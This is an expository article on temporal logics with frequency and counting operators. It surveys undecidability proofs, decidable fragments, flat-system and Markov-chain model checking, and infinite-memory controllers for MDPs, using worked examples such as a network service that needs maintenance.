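The word satisfies the formula. Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn say the formula describes balanced words, in which requests and grants match like opening and closing brackets. But r r g g does not satisfy it, because PM ignores the current position and so does not count the last grant. As printed, the formula is true of a balanced word followed by one more g. Their point still holds, since the language is not regular either way and the extra g can serve as an end marker.

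Their undecidability proof again begins with an equality. They define Half φ as "PM φ and PM not φ", which is true when φ holds at exactly half of the earlier positions. The proof then has four steps:

1. *Replacing "next".* Every position is either white or a shadow, and a position is white exactly if Half *white* is true there. Position 0 is white, because half of nothing is nothing. Position 1 has one position before it, and half of one is not a whole number, so it is a shadow. Position 2 is white because one of the two positions before it is white. The two kinds therefore alternate along the whole word.
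2. *Copying a label.* Each shadow has to repeat the labels of the white position just before it. At a white position p, exactly p/2 of the earlier positions are shadows. The formula requires that white positions with a label and shadows without its copy together make up half of the past. This is true exactly if the label and its copy have occurred equally often. Since the requirement applies at every white position, each pair has to agree. A separate formula covers the last pair.
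3. *Comparing two labels.* Because the shadows hold copies, the same trick works with two different labels. White positions with label *inc* and shadows without the copy of label *dec* make up half of the past exactly if *inc* and *dec* have occurred equally often.
4. *Recording the machine.* Each white position records one step of a Minsky machine, including its current state, its next state and what it does to each counter. A counter is zero exactly if the machine has increased and decreased it equally often. Counting also links each step to the next. Before every step, for each state other than the starting one, either the machine is now in that state or it has entered and left it equally often.

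This encoding represents a counter's value as the difference between two counts over the past, instead of writing the value out as the erratum does. Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn also prove undecidability for F together with an operator that marks the most frequent letter so far. If F is replaced by "next", the problem becomes NP-complete, and therefore decidable. A formula with at most d nested "next" operators depends only on the first d + 1 positions, so an algorithm can guess these positions and check the formula on them.

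### A fixed number of comparisons

Both proofs place a frequency condition under G to check a count at every step of an arbitrarily long computation. The known decidable fragments do not allow this.

Bollig and colleagues described one such fragment in 2012. It contains all LTL formulas and allows combining them with "and", "or", "next" and frequency-until. The left side of a frequency-until must be an ordinary LTL formula, while the right side may contain further frequency-untils. A formula must not negate a frequency-until or put one under G. The formula for k a's followed by k b's is in the fragment, as is the version with three letters. A decidable fragment can therefore express counting without a fixed limit.

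The algorithm keeps a balance for each frequency-until, like the one in the first table. It builds a graph of the obligations that the formula can create along a run, where each edge changes the balances by fixed amounts. Deciding whether a suitable path exists then reduces to solving systems of linear inequalities in whole numbers, for which algorithms are known.

Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn found a similar fragment for percentages of the past. It contains all LTL formulas and formulas of the form F (ψ and "φ held at fewer than 20% of earlier positions"), where the percentage and the comparison can vary. The fragment allows combining these formulas with "and" and "or", but not negating them. The problem is negating the F, which turns "at some position" into "at every position". Negating the percentage would only replace "fewer than 20%" with "at least 20%", which the fragment already has.

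With this restriction, each percentage has to be checked at only one position. The algorithm marks that position, the positions before it, and which of these satisfy φ. The percentage then becomes a linear inequality on the number of marks of each kind in the word. A Parikh automaton can check this inequality, because it is a finite automaton with linear inequalities on how often each letter occurs. Whether such an automaton accepts any word is decidable.

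For satisfiability, these restrictions exclude the most useful requirements, such as "at every inspection, the machine has been down for less than 5% of the time". Model checking is still possible for this requirement, because all runs of a system satisfy it exactly if no run satisfies its negation, *down* U≥0.05 *inspection*, which is in the 2012 fragment. An LTL formula can describe the moves of a finite system, so the same algorithm can search the system for a run that violates the requirement.

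This does not work for requirements that restart the count repeatedly. For example, G (*request* → (*up* U≥0.9 *answer*)) has a frequency-until under G, and its negation contains a negated frequency-until, so neither the formula nor its negation belongs to the fragment.

### Counting without subtraction

Another way to keep the logic decidable is to limit the counts instead of the places where they may appear. *Counting LTL* (Laroussinie, Meyer and Petonnet, 2010) adds conditions to "until" that bound how often certain formulas hold along the way. In one example, whenever process 1 requests a shared resource, process 1 eventually gets it, and process 2 gets it at most five times in the meantime. The conditions can also compare a sum of several counts, with positive weights, to a constant.

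Every formula of counting LTL has an equivalent in ordinary LTL, because an automaton only has to count up to the constant and can then stop. The counting formula can be shorter, though. To express "some stretch contains k a's and no b", an LTL formula needs at least k − 1 levels of nested temporal operators, whereas a counting LTL formula only needs to include the number k. The shorter formulas make satisfiability and model checking harder. Both need exponential memory in the worst case, while polynomial memory is enough for LTL.

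This logic cannot express percentages, because a limit of 5% failures, unlike a limit of five failures, grows with the length of the stretch. To express "up for at least 95% of the time", a condition would have to state that 20 times the number of *up* positions minus 19 times the number of all positions is at least 0. Laroussinie and colleagues proved that their logic becomes undecidable once conditions may use subtraction. Frequency-until needs only this one form of subtraction, but the logic that contains it is still undecidable.

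### Systems without choices inside loops

The fragments so far restrict the formula. Decker, Habermehl and colleagues (2017), in *Model-checking Counting Temporal Logics on Flat Structures*, instead restrict the system and allow every formula of the frequency-until logic. A non-probabilistic system is flat if each of its states lies on at most one simple loop, meaning a loop that does not repeat a state. A run of a flat system can go around a loop any number of times, but it cannot return to the loop after leaving it.

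A percentage then becomes an inequality between numbers of rounds. Their example is the formula r U≥2/3 q. Multiplied by 3, the balance goes up by 1 at each position with r and down by 2 at each position without r. Now consider a run that does the following:

1. It passes two positions without r, which changes the balance by −4.
2. It goes k times around a loop of two states, only one of which has r. Each round changes the balance by −1.
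3. It passes one more position without r, which changes the balance by −2.
4. It goes m times around a loop of one state with r. Each round changes the balance by +1.
5. It reaches q and stays there.

When the run first reaches q, the balance is m − k − 6, and after that it only falls. The formula is therefore true exactly if m is at least k + 6. In general, the algorithm guesses a sequence of paths and loops, labels each point with the parts of the formula that hold there, and uses counters to check the percentages. If the truth of one of these parts changes between rounds of a loop, the algorithm splits the loop into several copies so that the labels are correct for each copy.

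Decker and colleagues also studied branching-time logics, which include the phrases "on some path" and "on all paths". CTL requires one of these phrases directly before every temporal operator, while CTL* allows them anywhere. The next table gives the upper bounds for model checking. "Guessing" means that the algorithm may guess a solution and then only has to check it.

| Logic | Any finite system | Flat system |
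|---|---|---|
| LTL | polynomial memory | polynomial time with guessing |
| Frequency-until logic | undecidable | exponential time with guessing |
| CTL with frequency-until | exponential time | exponential time |
| CTL* with frequency-until | undecidable | exponential memory |

CTL with frequency-until remains decidable on all finite systems because each operator starts a new search for a path, so the algorithm needs only one counter at a time. The undecidability proof for the linear-time logic relies on several conditions applying to the same run.

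Flatness is a strong condition. A system that can either meet or miss each deadline and then moves on to the next one is not flat, because its states lie on two loops, one through *met* and one through *missed*. Decker and colleagues suggest searching for errors in a system that is not flat by checking its flat parts one by one. If a part contains a run that violates the requirement, the violation is real, but the system may still be incorrect even if no part contains one.

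### Series whose length is known in advance

LTLFS, a 2026 logic by Antonelli and colleagues, describes finite series of events whose length is known from the start. Its models include a target, such as "half of the results should be heads". It keeps "next" and "until" from LTL and adds operators that compare the results so far with the target. The next table shows two of these operators for four coin tosses that come up H, H, T, H.

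| Toss | Result | Share of heads so far | Heads so far as a share of all four tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H | 1 | 1/4 |
| 2 | H | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 | T | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 4 | H | 3/4 | 3/4 |

The share in the last column is the lowest final share of heads still possible, and it never falls. Once it exceeds the target, the series can no longer meet the target. The past-majority operator of Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn can't detect this, because its value doesn't depend on how many events are still to come.

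Other operators refer to all series of the given length that meet the target. One gives the probability of the next result, assuming that the series will meet the target and that all series that do so are equally likely. If the target is two heads in four tosses and the first two are tails, this operator gives heads a probability of 1 on the third toss.

This is different from the probability that a random process will meet the target. Antonelli and colleagues show the difference with a series of six pictures of engineers, three of which should show men. Suppose the system draws a man with probability 75% each time, and the first four pictures show two men and two women. It then meets the target with probability 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5%. Given that it meets the target, the fifth picture is equally likely to show a man or a woman.

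Because the length is fixed, checking a formula against a given series is a finite calculation, although a naive method can be slow. There are 20 ways to place three men among six pictures, but about 10²⁹ ways to place 50 men among 100. Antonelli and colleagues also discuss Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic, a recent logic for measured signals. Its counts are also finite, since it can require a formula to hold for at least a given number of samples within a fixed interval.

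Antonelli and colleagues leave a proof system and the study of the logic's other general properties to future work. If the length of the series were not fixed, it would probably be undecidable whether any series satisfies a given formula. LTLFS allows shares of the past inside "until", which can express "eventually", so it appears to contain everything that Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn's proof needs.

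## Checking systems in which nobody chooses

Frequency-until leads to undecidability because it compares exact counts at a single position, and a formula can require this comparison at every step of a run. The frequency-globally operator allows neither the exact comparison nor its repetition at every step. If it is the only operator added to LTL, model checking stays decidable for non-probabilistic systems and for Markov chains. The problem becomes much harder when a controller chooses actions.

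### Why a long-run share cannot encode a counter

As in the undecidability proofs, two lower bounds can together express an equality. The formula "G≥0.5 a and G≥0.5 (not a)" means that a holds at half of all positions in the long run. But a run that alternates between a and b, with an extra a after 10 letters, after 100, after 1,000 and so on, also satisfies the formula. It has infinitely many unmatched a's, but their share tends to zero. A formula of this kind therefore cannot enforce exact counter values.

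Putting a frequency-globally formula under G also doesn't change its meaning, because its truth value is the same at every position of a run. A formula with three frequency operators therefore reduces to a choice between cases, each with at most three conditions on long-run frequencies, however long the computation is.

For a finite system, the remaining step is to find which long-run shares its runs can produce. These depend only on how often a run goes around each loop relative to the others. Suppose a system keeps returning to a state *ready*, from which it can enter one of two loops. In the first loop it meets three of four deadlines, and in the second it meets one of two. If a run takes the first loop x times for every y times it takes the second, the share of met deadlines is (3x + y) / (4x + 2y), which is below 0.7 exactly when x is less than 2y. A run that alternates between the loops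 meets only two thirds of its deadlines, so the system violates G≥0.7 *met*.

In the flat system described earlier, the frequency-until formula was true if m was at least k + 6, and part of that 6 came from positions outside the loops. Such positions have no effect on a long-run share, so the inequality above has no constant term, and any multiple of a solution is also a solution. The algorithm can therefore look for fractional solutions, which is much easier than looking for whole-number ones.

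### Systems without chance

Tomita, Hiura and colleagues (2012), in *A Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Constraints*, turned this idea into a general algorithm. Their logic puts bounds on the long-run average of payments. If the payment is 1 wherever φ holds and 0 elsewhere, this average is the frequency of φ. Payments can also represent costs. In one example, a machine costs 4 per step while it is on, 6 to boot and 5 to shut down, and the long-run average cost must stay below 3.

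Payments can also express that a system answers more than 90% of its requests. Each answered request gets 1 and each unanswered one gets −9, as in the count described earlier, and the average must be above 0. A run with no requests, or with ever rarer ones, has an average of 0 and fails, so the condition also requires requests to fill a non-negligible share of the run. In the 2011 logic with conditional frequencies, a run without requests passes.

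The algorithm translates a formula into a weighted Büchi automaton. A Büchi automaton accepts a run if it can read the run while visiting one of its marked states infinitely often. It may be nondeterministic, meaning it can have several possible moves for the same letter, and one successful sequence of moves is enough. In the weighted version, each move also carries numbers whose long-run averages must meet given thresholds.

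The difficulty is to put the right weight on each move. Consider G≥0.5 (*waiting* U *answer*), and suppose that every wait ends with either an answer or a timeout. A waiting position counts as a success only if the wait ends with an answer, but the automaton has to assign a weight to that position when it reads it. It therefore guesses. The translation works as follows:

1. Remove nested frequency formulas by case distinctions. Each case then consists of an ordinary LTL formula and a list of conditions on long-run averages.
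2. For each formula ψ whose frequency matters and which depends on later positions, add a new proposition g. The automaton guesses at every position whether g is true, and the weight is 1 if it is and 0 if it is not.
3. Add the requirement G (g ↔ ψ), which is ordinary LTL, so that the guess has to be right at every position.
4. Translate the LTL part into a Büchi automaton, combine it with the system, and search for an accepted run.

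To check a requirement, the algorithm applies these steps to the requirement's negation. Guessing is safe because every run has exactly one correct sequence of guesses and the third step rejects all others, so the weights are always correct. The algorithm also doesn't have to guess while the system is running, because it only has to establish that a run exists and can choose the run and the guesses together.

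For a single "until", the guess can be very simple. In *Long-run Satisfaction of Path Properties*, Baier, Bertrand and colleagues (2019) compute the highest frequency of "a until b" that any run of a system can reach. When a run enters a stretch of a's from which the "until" can still hold or fail, their method guesses one of two modes. In the first, the positions have weight 1 and the run may not leave the stretch in a way that breaks the "until". In the second, the positions have weight 0 and the run may not move on to b. The computation takes only polynomial time.

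Without guessing, the translation would not work for all formulas. Tomita and colleagues state, omitting the proof, that no deterministic automaton with such weights recognises a certain formula of the same kind as the waiting example, even with a Rabin condition. The example suggests that this is because a deterministic automaton would have to count all the waiting positions at once when the answer arrives. Waits can be arbitrarily long, but each move can add only a bounded amount. Formulas such as X *answer* do not cause this problem, since the automaton can check them one position later.

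The search in step 4 uses one variable for each move, which represents how often a run makes that move relative to the others. Linear constraints require the run to leave every state as often as it enters it and the weighted sums to meet the thresholds. The algorithm looks for solutions within sets of states that can all reach one another and that contain a marked state. If a solution consists of several separate loops, the run can go around each loop more and more times before it moves to the next, so that the moves between loops take up a vanishing share of the run. If a condition requires only that the average keeps returning to some low or high value, the algorithm solves a separate system for it, and the run alternates between the solutions in blocks of rapidly increasing length.

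Checking takes time polynomial in the size of the system and exponential in the size of the formula. Satisfiability is also decidable in exponential time. Tomita and colleagues estimate that an earlier method for a related logic took time exponential in the size of the system. Linear programming with the same inequalities also solves the more general problem of finding the highest or lowest long-run average that a specification allows. For example, a designer can find the lowest average cost of a machine that has to answer 90% of its requests.

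### Markov chains: a probability instead of a guess

In a Markov chain, chance decides whether a request is answered. A search that chooses a run and guesses what happens later in it can show that a violating run exists, but not how probable such runs are. *On Frequency LTL in Probabilistic Systems*, by Vojtěch Forejt and Jan Krčál, gives an algorithm that computes the probability that the inner formula holds from a given state, instead of guessing what follows.

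Consider a machine with two states, *ok* and *failed*. At each step a working machine fails with probability 0.01, and a failed machine is back in order with probability 0.5. The requirement is G≥0.98 *ok*. The algorithm takes these steps:

1. **Find the bottom components and the long-run share of time that a run spends in each of their states.** Here both states form one bottom component. A run has to leave *ok* as often as it returns, so 0.01 times the share of *ok* equals 0.5 times the share of *failed*. The share of *ok* is therefore 0.5/0.51 = 50/51, or about 0.9804, and the share of *failed* is 1/51.
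2. **Pick a frequency formula G≥p φ whose inner formula φ is ordinary LTL, and compute the probability of φ from each state in a bottom component.** The automata method for LTL does this. For φ = *ok*, the probabilities are 1 and 0.
3. **For each bottom component, multiply each state's share by its probability and add up the products.** If the sum is at least p, attach a new label to every state of the component. Here the sum is 0.9804, so both states get the label.
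4. **Replace G≥p φ by "F *label*".**
5. **Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no frequency operator is left, and then compute the probability of the remaining LTL formula from the initial state.**

In the example, every state has the label, so the requirement is true with probability 1. With a bound of 0.99, the sum is too small, so no state gets the label and the probability is 0.

The next table shows other inner formulas on the same machine.

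| Inner formula | Probability from *ok* | Probability from *failed* | Long-run share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ok* | 1 | 0 | 0.9804 |
| *ok* and X *ok* | 0.99 | 0 | 0.9706 |
| *ok* now and at the next nine positions | 0.9135 | 0 | 0.8956 |
| *failed* → X *ok* | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9902 |

The share for "*ok* now and next" is 50/51 × 0.99. If the machine's state at each position were independent of its state at the previous one, the share would be 0.9804 squared, or about 0.961. The actual share is higher because a failure lasts two positions on average, so failed positions cluster. In the last row, positions without a failure count as successes, so the machine meets a 99% requirement for immediate repair even though it repairs only half of its failures at the next position.

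Some earlier logics for probabilistic systems already had an operator for long-run shares. They evaluate every subformula state by state, so each state counts as one or zero and the check is a simple average of these values. In frequency LTL, "*ok* and X *ok*" may be true at one visit to *ok* and false at the next, so step 2 gives the state a weight of 0.99.

### Why the label needs an "eventually", and how nesting works

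The algorithm has to use "F *label*" because the label is false before a run enters a bottom component, while the frequency formula already has its final truth value. Suppose the machine starts in a state called *boot*. With probability 0.9 it enters the component above, and with probability 0.1 it enters a similar one in which repair succeeds with probability only 0.1 per step. In this second component, the share of *ok* is 0.1/0.11, or about 0.909. Only the first component gets the label for G≥0.98 *ok*, so "F *label*" is true from *boot* with probability 0.9, which is the correct answer. The label alone is false in *boot* and would give 0.

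A nested formula takes one round per operator. For G≥0.95 (*ok* or G≥0.98 *ok*), the first round replaces the inner frequency formula and leaves G≥0.95 (*ok* or F *label*). In the fast component, the part in brackets holds from both states, so the weighted sum is 1. In the slow component, it holds only from *ok*, so the sum is 0.909, below 0.95. The second round therefore labels only the fast component, and the result is again 0.9.

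Each round makes the formula shorter, unlike the case distinctions described earlier. The algorithm needs one round for each frequency operator, and each round is an ordinary LTL calculation. The total time is polynomial in the size of the Markov chain and doubly exponential in the size of the formula, the same as for LTL without frequencies. The algorithm covers all of frequency LTL, with any bounds, any nesting and negation anywhere.

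### Why the average converges

The algorithm is correct only if almost every run in a bottom component has the weighted sum as its long-run share. *On Frequency LTL in Probabilistic Systems* explains that the obvious standard theorems don't apply directly. The strong law of large numbers deals with independent events, but whether a formula holds at one position is generally not independent of whether it holds at another. For instance, if F *answer* holds at position 100, it holds at every earlier position. The ergodic theorem for Markov chains allows for dependence, but it averages quantities that depend only on the current state, whereas F *answer* depends on everything that follows.

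The proof uses a law of large numbers for weakly correlated events, based on a 1988 result by Russell Lyons. The law applies to a sequence of variables that are each 0 or 1 and all have the same mean. If the correlation between any two variables shrinks exponentially with their distance in the sequence, the running average of the sequence converges to that mean with probability 1.

The proof handles each state t separately so that the variables have the same mean. The first variable is 1 if φ holds from the first visit to t, the second is 1 if φ holds from the second visit, and so on. Each variable's mean is the probability of φ from t, because the future of a Markov chain depends only on its current state.

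It remains to show that the correlation fades. Start the Rabin automaton for φ at the i-th visit to t, and let it run alongside the chain. Once the chain and the automaton together have entered a bottom component of their product, the verdict on φ is settled, because from there either almost all continuations satisfy φ or almost none do. If this happens before the j-th visit, the i-th verdict has no correlation with the j-th, which depends only on what happens from the j-th visit on. Let M be the number of states in the product and r the smallest transition probability in it. In every M steps, the product has a chance of at least r to the power M of entering a bottom component. The probability that the verdict is still open after k steps is therefore at most

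(1 − r^M)^⌊k/M⌋

where ⌊k/M⌋ is k/M rounded down. This bound falls exponentially as k grows, so the average for each state converges to the probability of φ from that state. Weighting these averages by the share of time spent in each state gives the sum in step 3.

The same result also follows from a more general version of the theorem, given in the lecture notes *Proof of the Ergodic Theorem*. This version averages functions of the whole remaining sequence, so it allows formulas such as F *answer*. It requires a stationary process, one whose probabilities do not change over time. A chain that starts in a fixed state usually isn't stationary, but it becomes stationary if its first state is drawn according to the long-run shares. Every state of a bottom component has a positive share, so whatever is almost certain for the random start is also almost certain for each fixed one.

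### All or nothing inside a bottom component

All runs that enter the same bottom component have the same long-run share, apart from a set of runs with probability 0. So once a run is inside a bottom component, a frequency formula is true with probability 1 or 0. A probability in between, such as the 0.9 in the example with *boot*, can come only from uncertainty about which component the run will enter. Baier and colleagues point out the same effect for Markov chains whose states can all reach one another.

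The probability drops from 1 to 0 when the bound exceeds the weighted sum. G≥p *ok* still holds with probability 1 when p is exactly 50/51, because the share converges to this value, but requiring more than 50/51 gives probability 0. The result is just as sensitive to the numbers in the model. If the machine fails with probability 1.02% per step instead of 1%, the share of *ok* is just above 98%, so the 98% requirement still holds with probability 1. At 1.03%, the share is about 97.98% and the probability is 0. Engineers usually have to estimate failure rates, and few estimates are that precise. The weighted sum from step 3 is more informative than this probability because it shows how close the system is to the bound.

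We can also infer little about short periods from the verdict. The 99% requirement has probability 0 for this machine, but if the machine starts in *ok*, it gets through its first 100 positions without a failure with probability 0.99⁹⁹, or about 37%.

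## Controllers that make violations ever rarer

In a Markov chain, fixed probabilities determine the long-run share of violations. An MDP's controller can change its behaviour over time, so it can push this share towards a value that no fixed routine reaches. This happens when every frequency bound is 1, because violations may then continue forever as long as their share tends to zero. *On Frequency LTL in Probabilistic Systems* gives an algorithm that finds the best controller in this case.

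### A service that must go down now and then

Its main example is the network service that needs maintenance infinitely often. The service has five states:

| State | Propositions that hold | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | *waiting* | depends on the controller |
| Query | *query* | response |
| Response | *response* | waiting |
| Quiet maintenance | *maintenance* | waiting |
| Lost query | *maintenance* and *query* | waiting |

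The controller has a choice only in the waiting state. If it waits, a query arrives at the next position with probability 0.5, and otherwise the service is still waiting. If it starts maintenance, this takes one position, and a query arrives during it with probability 0.5. The service never answers such a query. The requirement is

G F *maintenance* and G≥1 (*query* → X *response*)

The implication fails only in the lost-query state, so this state must take up a share of 0.

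No LTL formula of the same shape expresses this requirement. If F G replaces G≥1, no controller can satisfy the formula with positive probability, because each maintenance loses a query with probability 0.5, so infinitely many maintenances almost surely lose infinitely many queries. If G F replaces G≥1, a controller that starts maintenance at every opportunity satisfies the formula without ever answering a query.

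If the controller has finite memory, every run ends up in a bottom component of the resulting finite Markov chain. If the controller ever starts maintenance inside this component, it does so at a fixed positive share of positions, and half of these starts lead to a lost query. The share of lost queries is then positive, so the frequency condition fails. If the controller never starts maintenance there, G F *maintenance* fails. So every finite-memory strategy satisfies the requirement with probability 0.

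A strategy that can count visits to the waiting state satisfies it with probability 1. The strategy starts maintenance on visits 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and waits on all others, so maintenance never stops for good. The first million visits include 20 maintenances and at most 20 lost queries. In general, the first 2ʲ visits contain at most j + 1 lost queries, and (j + 1)/2ʲ tends to zero.

Ordinary LTL never forces a controller to make violations ever rarer. The automata method always yields a finite-memory strategy for LTL, since the controller only has to remember the state of the automaton.

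### The same effect without chance or conflict

In the network service, two parts of the requirement conflict, but *On Frequency LTL in Probabilistic Systems* notes that a single formula such as G≥1 (a U b) can also require infinite memory. Baier and colleagues give an example, a non-probabilistic system with three states labelled a, b and c. From a it can stay there or move to b, from b it moves to c, and from c it returns to a.

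The formula a U b holds at every a that a b eventually follows, and at b itself, but it fails at c. If a run repeats *a b c*, the frequency is 2/3. If it repeats n letters a followed by *b c*, the frequency is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which gets as close to 1 as desired but never reaches it. If the run stays in a forever, b never comes and the frequency drops to 0. To reach 1, the run has to lengthen its stays in a without ever staying for good:

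a b c, a a b c, a a a a b c, a a a a a a a a b c, …

Baier and colleagues also show when this can happen. In a system without chance whose states can all reach one another, the highest frequency of a U b is 1 exactly if some loop consists entirely of states from which a U b can still come true. If the system has no loop on which the formula stays neither guaranteed nor ruled out, one bit of memory is enough to reach the highest frequency.

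### Accumulating and reaching

Both examples follow the same pattern, and the general algorithm looks for it in every MDP. While a run stays in a, each position adds an obligation: b has to come later, and a has to hold until then. Since the obligations are all alike, a single visit to b meets them all at once. The controller can therefore alternate between two phases:

1. In an *accumulating* phase, it stays in a part of the system where every position can still satisfy the formulas inside the frequency operators. It collects obligations and need not meet them yet.
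2. In a *reaching* phase, it meets all the obligations collected so far. In the network service, the reaching phase is the maintenance, which the G F part demands. The responses to earlier queries come by themselves.

Positions in a reaching phase may violate the formulas. In a finite system, the average length of a reaching phase stays below some fixed limit, so if the accumulating phases keep growing, the share of positions in reaching phases tends to zero. The accumulating phases can grow slowly. For example, maintenance on visits 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would also satisfy the requirement, with at most 1,000 lost queries in the first million visits instead of at most 20.

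### Bookkeeping for unboundedly many obligations

The algorithm has to establish whether a system allows such phases. Each obligation is a formula that must hold from a certain position on, and a Rabin automaton can check it. The controller would have to start a new copy of the automaton at nearly every position, with no limit on the number of copies. But copies in the same state behave identically from then on, so the controller only needs to remember which states are occupied, not how many copies are in each.

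A copy also needs a record of which of its Rabin pairs (L, K) it is going to satisfy. *On Frequency LTL in Probabilistic Systems* lets each copy commit to one pair at a moment of the controller's choosing. After that, the copy must never visit L again, and it must visit K over and over. Every occupied automaton state carries one of four marks:

| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Uncommitted | The copy has not yet chosen a pair |
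| Owed | The copy has chosen a pair and still has to visit K in the current round |
| Paid | The copy has visited K in the current round |
| Broken | The copy has visited L after choosing the pair |

The states of the product MDP are all combinations of a state of the original system and a collection of such marked automaton states. At each position, the controller chooses an ordinary action, which uncommitted copies should commit, and whether to start new copies. Then all copies read the current position and move. When every copy is marked "paid", the round ends, the marks return to "owed" except on copies that immediately visit K again, and the next round begins.

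The next table shows one short round of the network service. The main automaton checks G F *maintenance*, and each copy of a small automaton checks *query* → X *response* from one position. A copy is "settled" once its implication is certain to be true.

| Position | State | Collection on arrival | Controller's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Waiting | main: owed | wait, start a copy |
| 1 | Query | main: owed; settled: uncommitted | commit the old copy, start a copy |
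| 2 | Response | main: owed; settled: paid; expecting a response: uncommitted | commit the old copy, start a copy |
| 3 | Waiting | main: owed; settled: paid; settled: uncommitted | commit the old copy, start maintenance |
| 4 | Lost query | main: owed; settled: paid | start no copy |
| 5 | Waiting | main: paid; settled: paid | next round |

By position 5, three copies share a single entry. The controller starts no copy at position 4 because the implication is false there, and a copy would end up in a state from which it can never accept. Unlike "always", G≥1 lets the controller skip positions. To keep the frequency at 1, the share of positions it skips must tend to 0, so the accumulating phases have to grow.

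If rounds end infinitely often, every copy has committed, has never broken its commitment and has visited K in every later round. Every copy therefore accepts, and the formula holds at every position where the controller started one. The algorithm searches the product for a region where the controller can stay for any length of time while starting copies at every position, from which it can almost surely finish the round, and to which it can almost surely return. The search always ends because the product is finite.

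### Reaching a set of winning positions

Not every run has to satisfy the requirement, and the formula may contain several frequency operators of which only some matter. Suppose it contains n subformulas of the form G≥1 φ. For each subset of them, the algorithm substitutes "true" for the members and "false" for the others, as in the earlier case distinctions, and a main automaton checks the LTL formula that remains. For instance, the formula

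X *query* and G F *maintenance* and G≥1 (*query* → X *response*)

has one frequency part. With "true" in its place, the main automaton has to check "X *query* and G F *maintenance*".

A pair of a system state and a main-automaton state is winning if, from there, some strategy almost surely makes the automaton accept and also satisfies all the frequency formulas in the chosen subset. The proof's central result is that some strategy satisfies the whole formula with probability x if and only if some strategy reaches a set of winning pairs with probability x. In the example, the service starts in the waiting state and the controller waits. With probability 0.5 a query arrives at position 1, and from then on the powers-of-two strategy succeeds almost surely. Otherwise the first part of the formula is false whatever the controller does later, so the best possible probability is 0.5.

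One direction of this result is easy, because a controller that reaches a winning pair can switch to the strategy that wins from there. The other direction requires showing that any successful strategy passes through such pairs. The truth of a frequency formula never changes along a run, so each run satisfies a fixed subset of the n formulas. By Lévy's zero-one law, the probability of an event, given the history so far, tends to 1 along almost every run on which the event occurs and to 0 along almost every other run. So almost every successful run reaches a point where its subset is nearly certain, with probability at least 1 − λ for a very small λ. The proof puts the pairs at these points into the set.

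The last step computes the highest probability of reaching a winning pair, as in the method for LTL, but the winning regions come from the product with collections instead of from end components that meet Rabin's condition.

### Strategies that behave senselessly at frequency 0

A gap remains between "nearly certain" and "certain". A strategy that satisfies the requirement may take pointless actions, as long as the fraction of the run they occupy tends to zero, and it need not have accumulating phases. The proof has to convert such a strategy into one with accumulating phases.

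*On Frequency LTL in Probabilistic Systems* illustrates this by adding an action *decline* to the network service. In the query state, this action sends the service back to waiting without a response. The powers-of-two strategy can be changed to decline with probability 1/2ⁱ on the i-th visit to the query state. The paper says this strategy satisfies the requirement with probability one half, but the correct value is 1. The expected number of declined queries over the whole infinite run is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so almost every run contains only finitely many, which don't affect the frequency.

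But the response is never certain at a visit to the query state, so every copy of the automaton that the controller starts there has some chance of failing, however small. The bookkeeping requires every copy to succeed almost surely, so nothing accumulates in the query state, even though the strategy works.

It would be easier if the controller were certain to decline on visits 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Declining on those visits is just as pointless and even leaves infinitely many queries unanswered, but the controller could start a copy on every visit except those. In the random version every visit carries the risk, so there is no visit to leave out.

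In this example the repair is to never decline. For a single obligation in a finite system, a small enough λ guarantees that a repair exists. The system and the automaton together have finitely many states, so the best probabilities of meeting the obligation from these states form a finite list. If λ is smaller than the gap between 1 and the highest number below 1 on the list, a strategy that meets the obligation with probability more than 1 − λ shows that probability 1 is possible. Most of the proof deals with the harder problem of finding one strategy that meets all the accumulated obligations together with the main automaton's, since removing the senseless behaviour for one obligation must not prevent the strategy from meeting another. λ appears only in the proof and affects neither the running time nor the resulting strategy.

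### Exactly which formulas the result covers

The theorem applies to frequency LTL formulas in which every frequency bound is 1, frequencies are measured by the limit inferior, and "not" appears only directly in front of atomic propositions. For such formulas, an algorithm can decide whether some strategy reaches a given probability of satisfying the formula, and can compute the highest possible probability. The running time is polynomial in the size of the MDP and doubly exponential in the size of the formula, as for LTL.

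The condition on "not" doesn't restrict the LTL part, because every LTL formula can be written in this form if G is available as an operator of its own. "Until" may appear inside G≥1, and frequency operators may be nested in one another. The condition excludes negating a frequency formula, as in "if queries get answers with frequency 1, then maintenance happens infinitely often". To satisfy this formula by making the "if" part false, the controller would have to keep the share of violations from tending to zero.

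The algorithm relies on this exclusion because, when it replaces a frequency formula with "false", it doesn't ensure that the formula is false. A replaced formula that turns out to be true can make the whole requirement false only if a negation surrounds that formula.

The bookkeeping would also fail at another point if the bound were below 1. With a bound of 0.9, for example, the controller may leave a tenth of its obligations unmet, so it would have to know how many copies are in each state. Later in 2015, Forejt and colleagues handled such bounds for a smaller class of formulas. They called the product for bound 1 ad hoc because it depends so heavily on the form strategies take in that case.

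### What a machine that must be built can do

A strategy with infinite memory needs only finite memory at any point in a run. The powers-of-two strategy stores one number, the count of visits so far, which takes about log₂ N bits after N visits. If one position lasts a microsecond, a 64-bit counter overflows after about 1.2 million years. The strategy also has a finite description, consisting of one routine for each phase and a rule for how fast the phases grow.

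An engineer still has to specify what happens when the counter is full. If it stays at its highest value, 2⁶⁴ − 1, it never reaches a power of two again, so maintenance stops and the strategy fails the G F part. If it restarts from zero, maintenance continues forever, but the share of lost queries tends to a tiny positive number instead of zero, which formally violates G≥1.

The growing gaps are a bigger practical problem. Under the powers-of-two strategy, the wait between two maintenances is about as long as the service had been running before it. If one maintenance comes after a year of operation, the next two come after about two and four years of operation. G F *maintenance* sets no limit on the gaps, and frequency 1 rules out any fixed limit, because maintenance at least once every k visits would lose a positive share of queries.

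A finite-memory controller can keep a fixed gap between maintenances, but it gives up frequency 1. Suppose it starts maintenance on every k-th visit to the waiting state. Whichever action it takes, the next visit comes two positions later on average, and half of all maintenances lose a query, so the implication fails at 1/(4k) of positions. A query is equally likely after every visit, so one query in k is lost.

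| Maintenance on | Frequency of *query* → X *response* | Queries lost |
|---|---|---|
| every visit | 75% | all |
| every 5th visit | 95% | 1 in 5 |
| every 20th visit | 98.75% | 1 in 20 |
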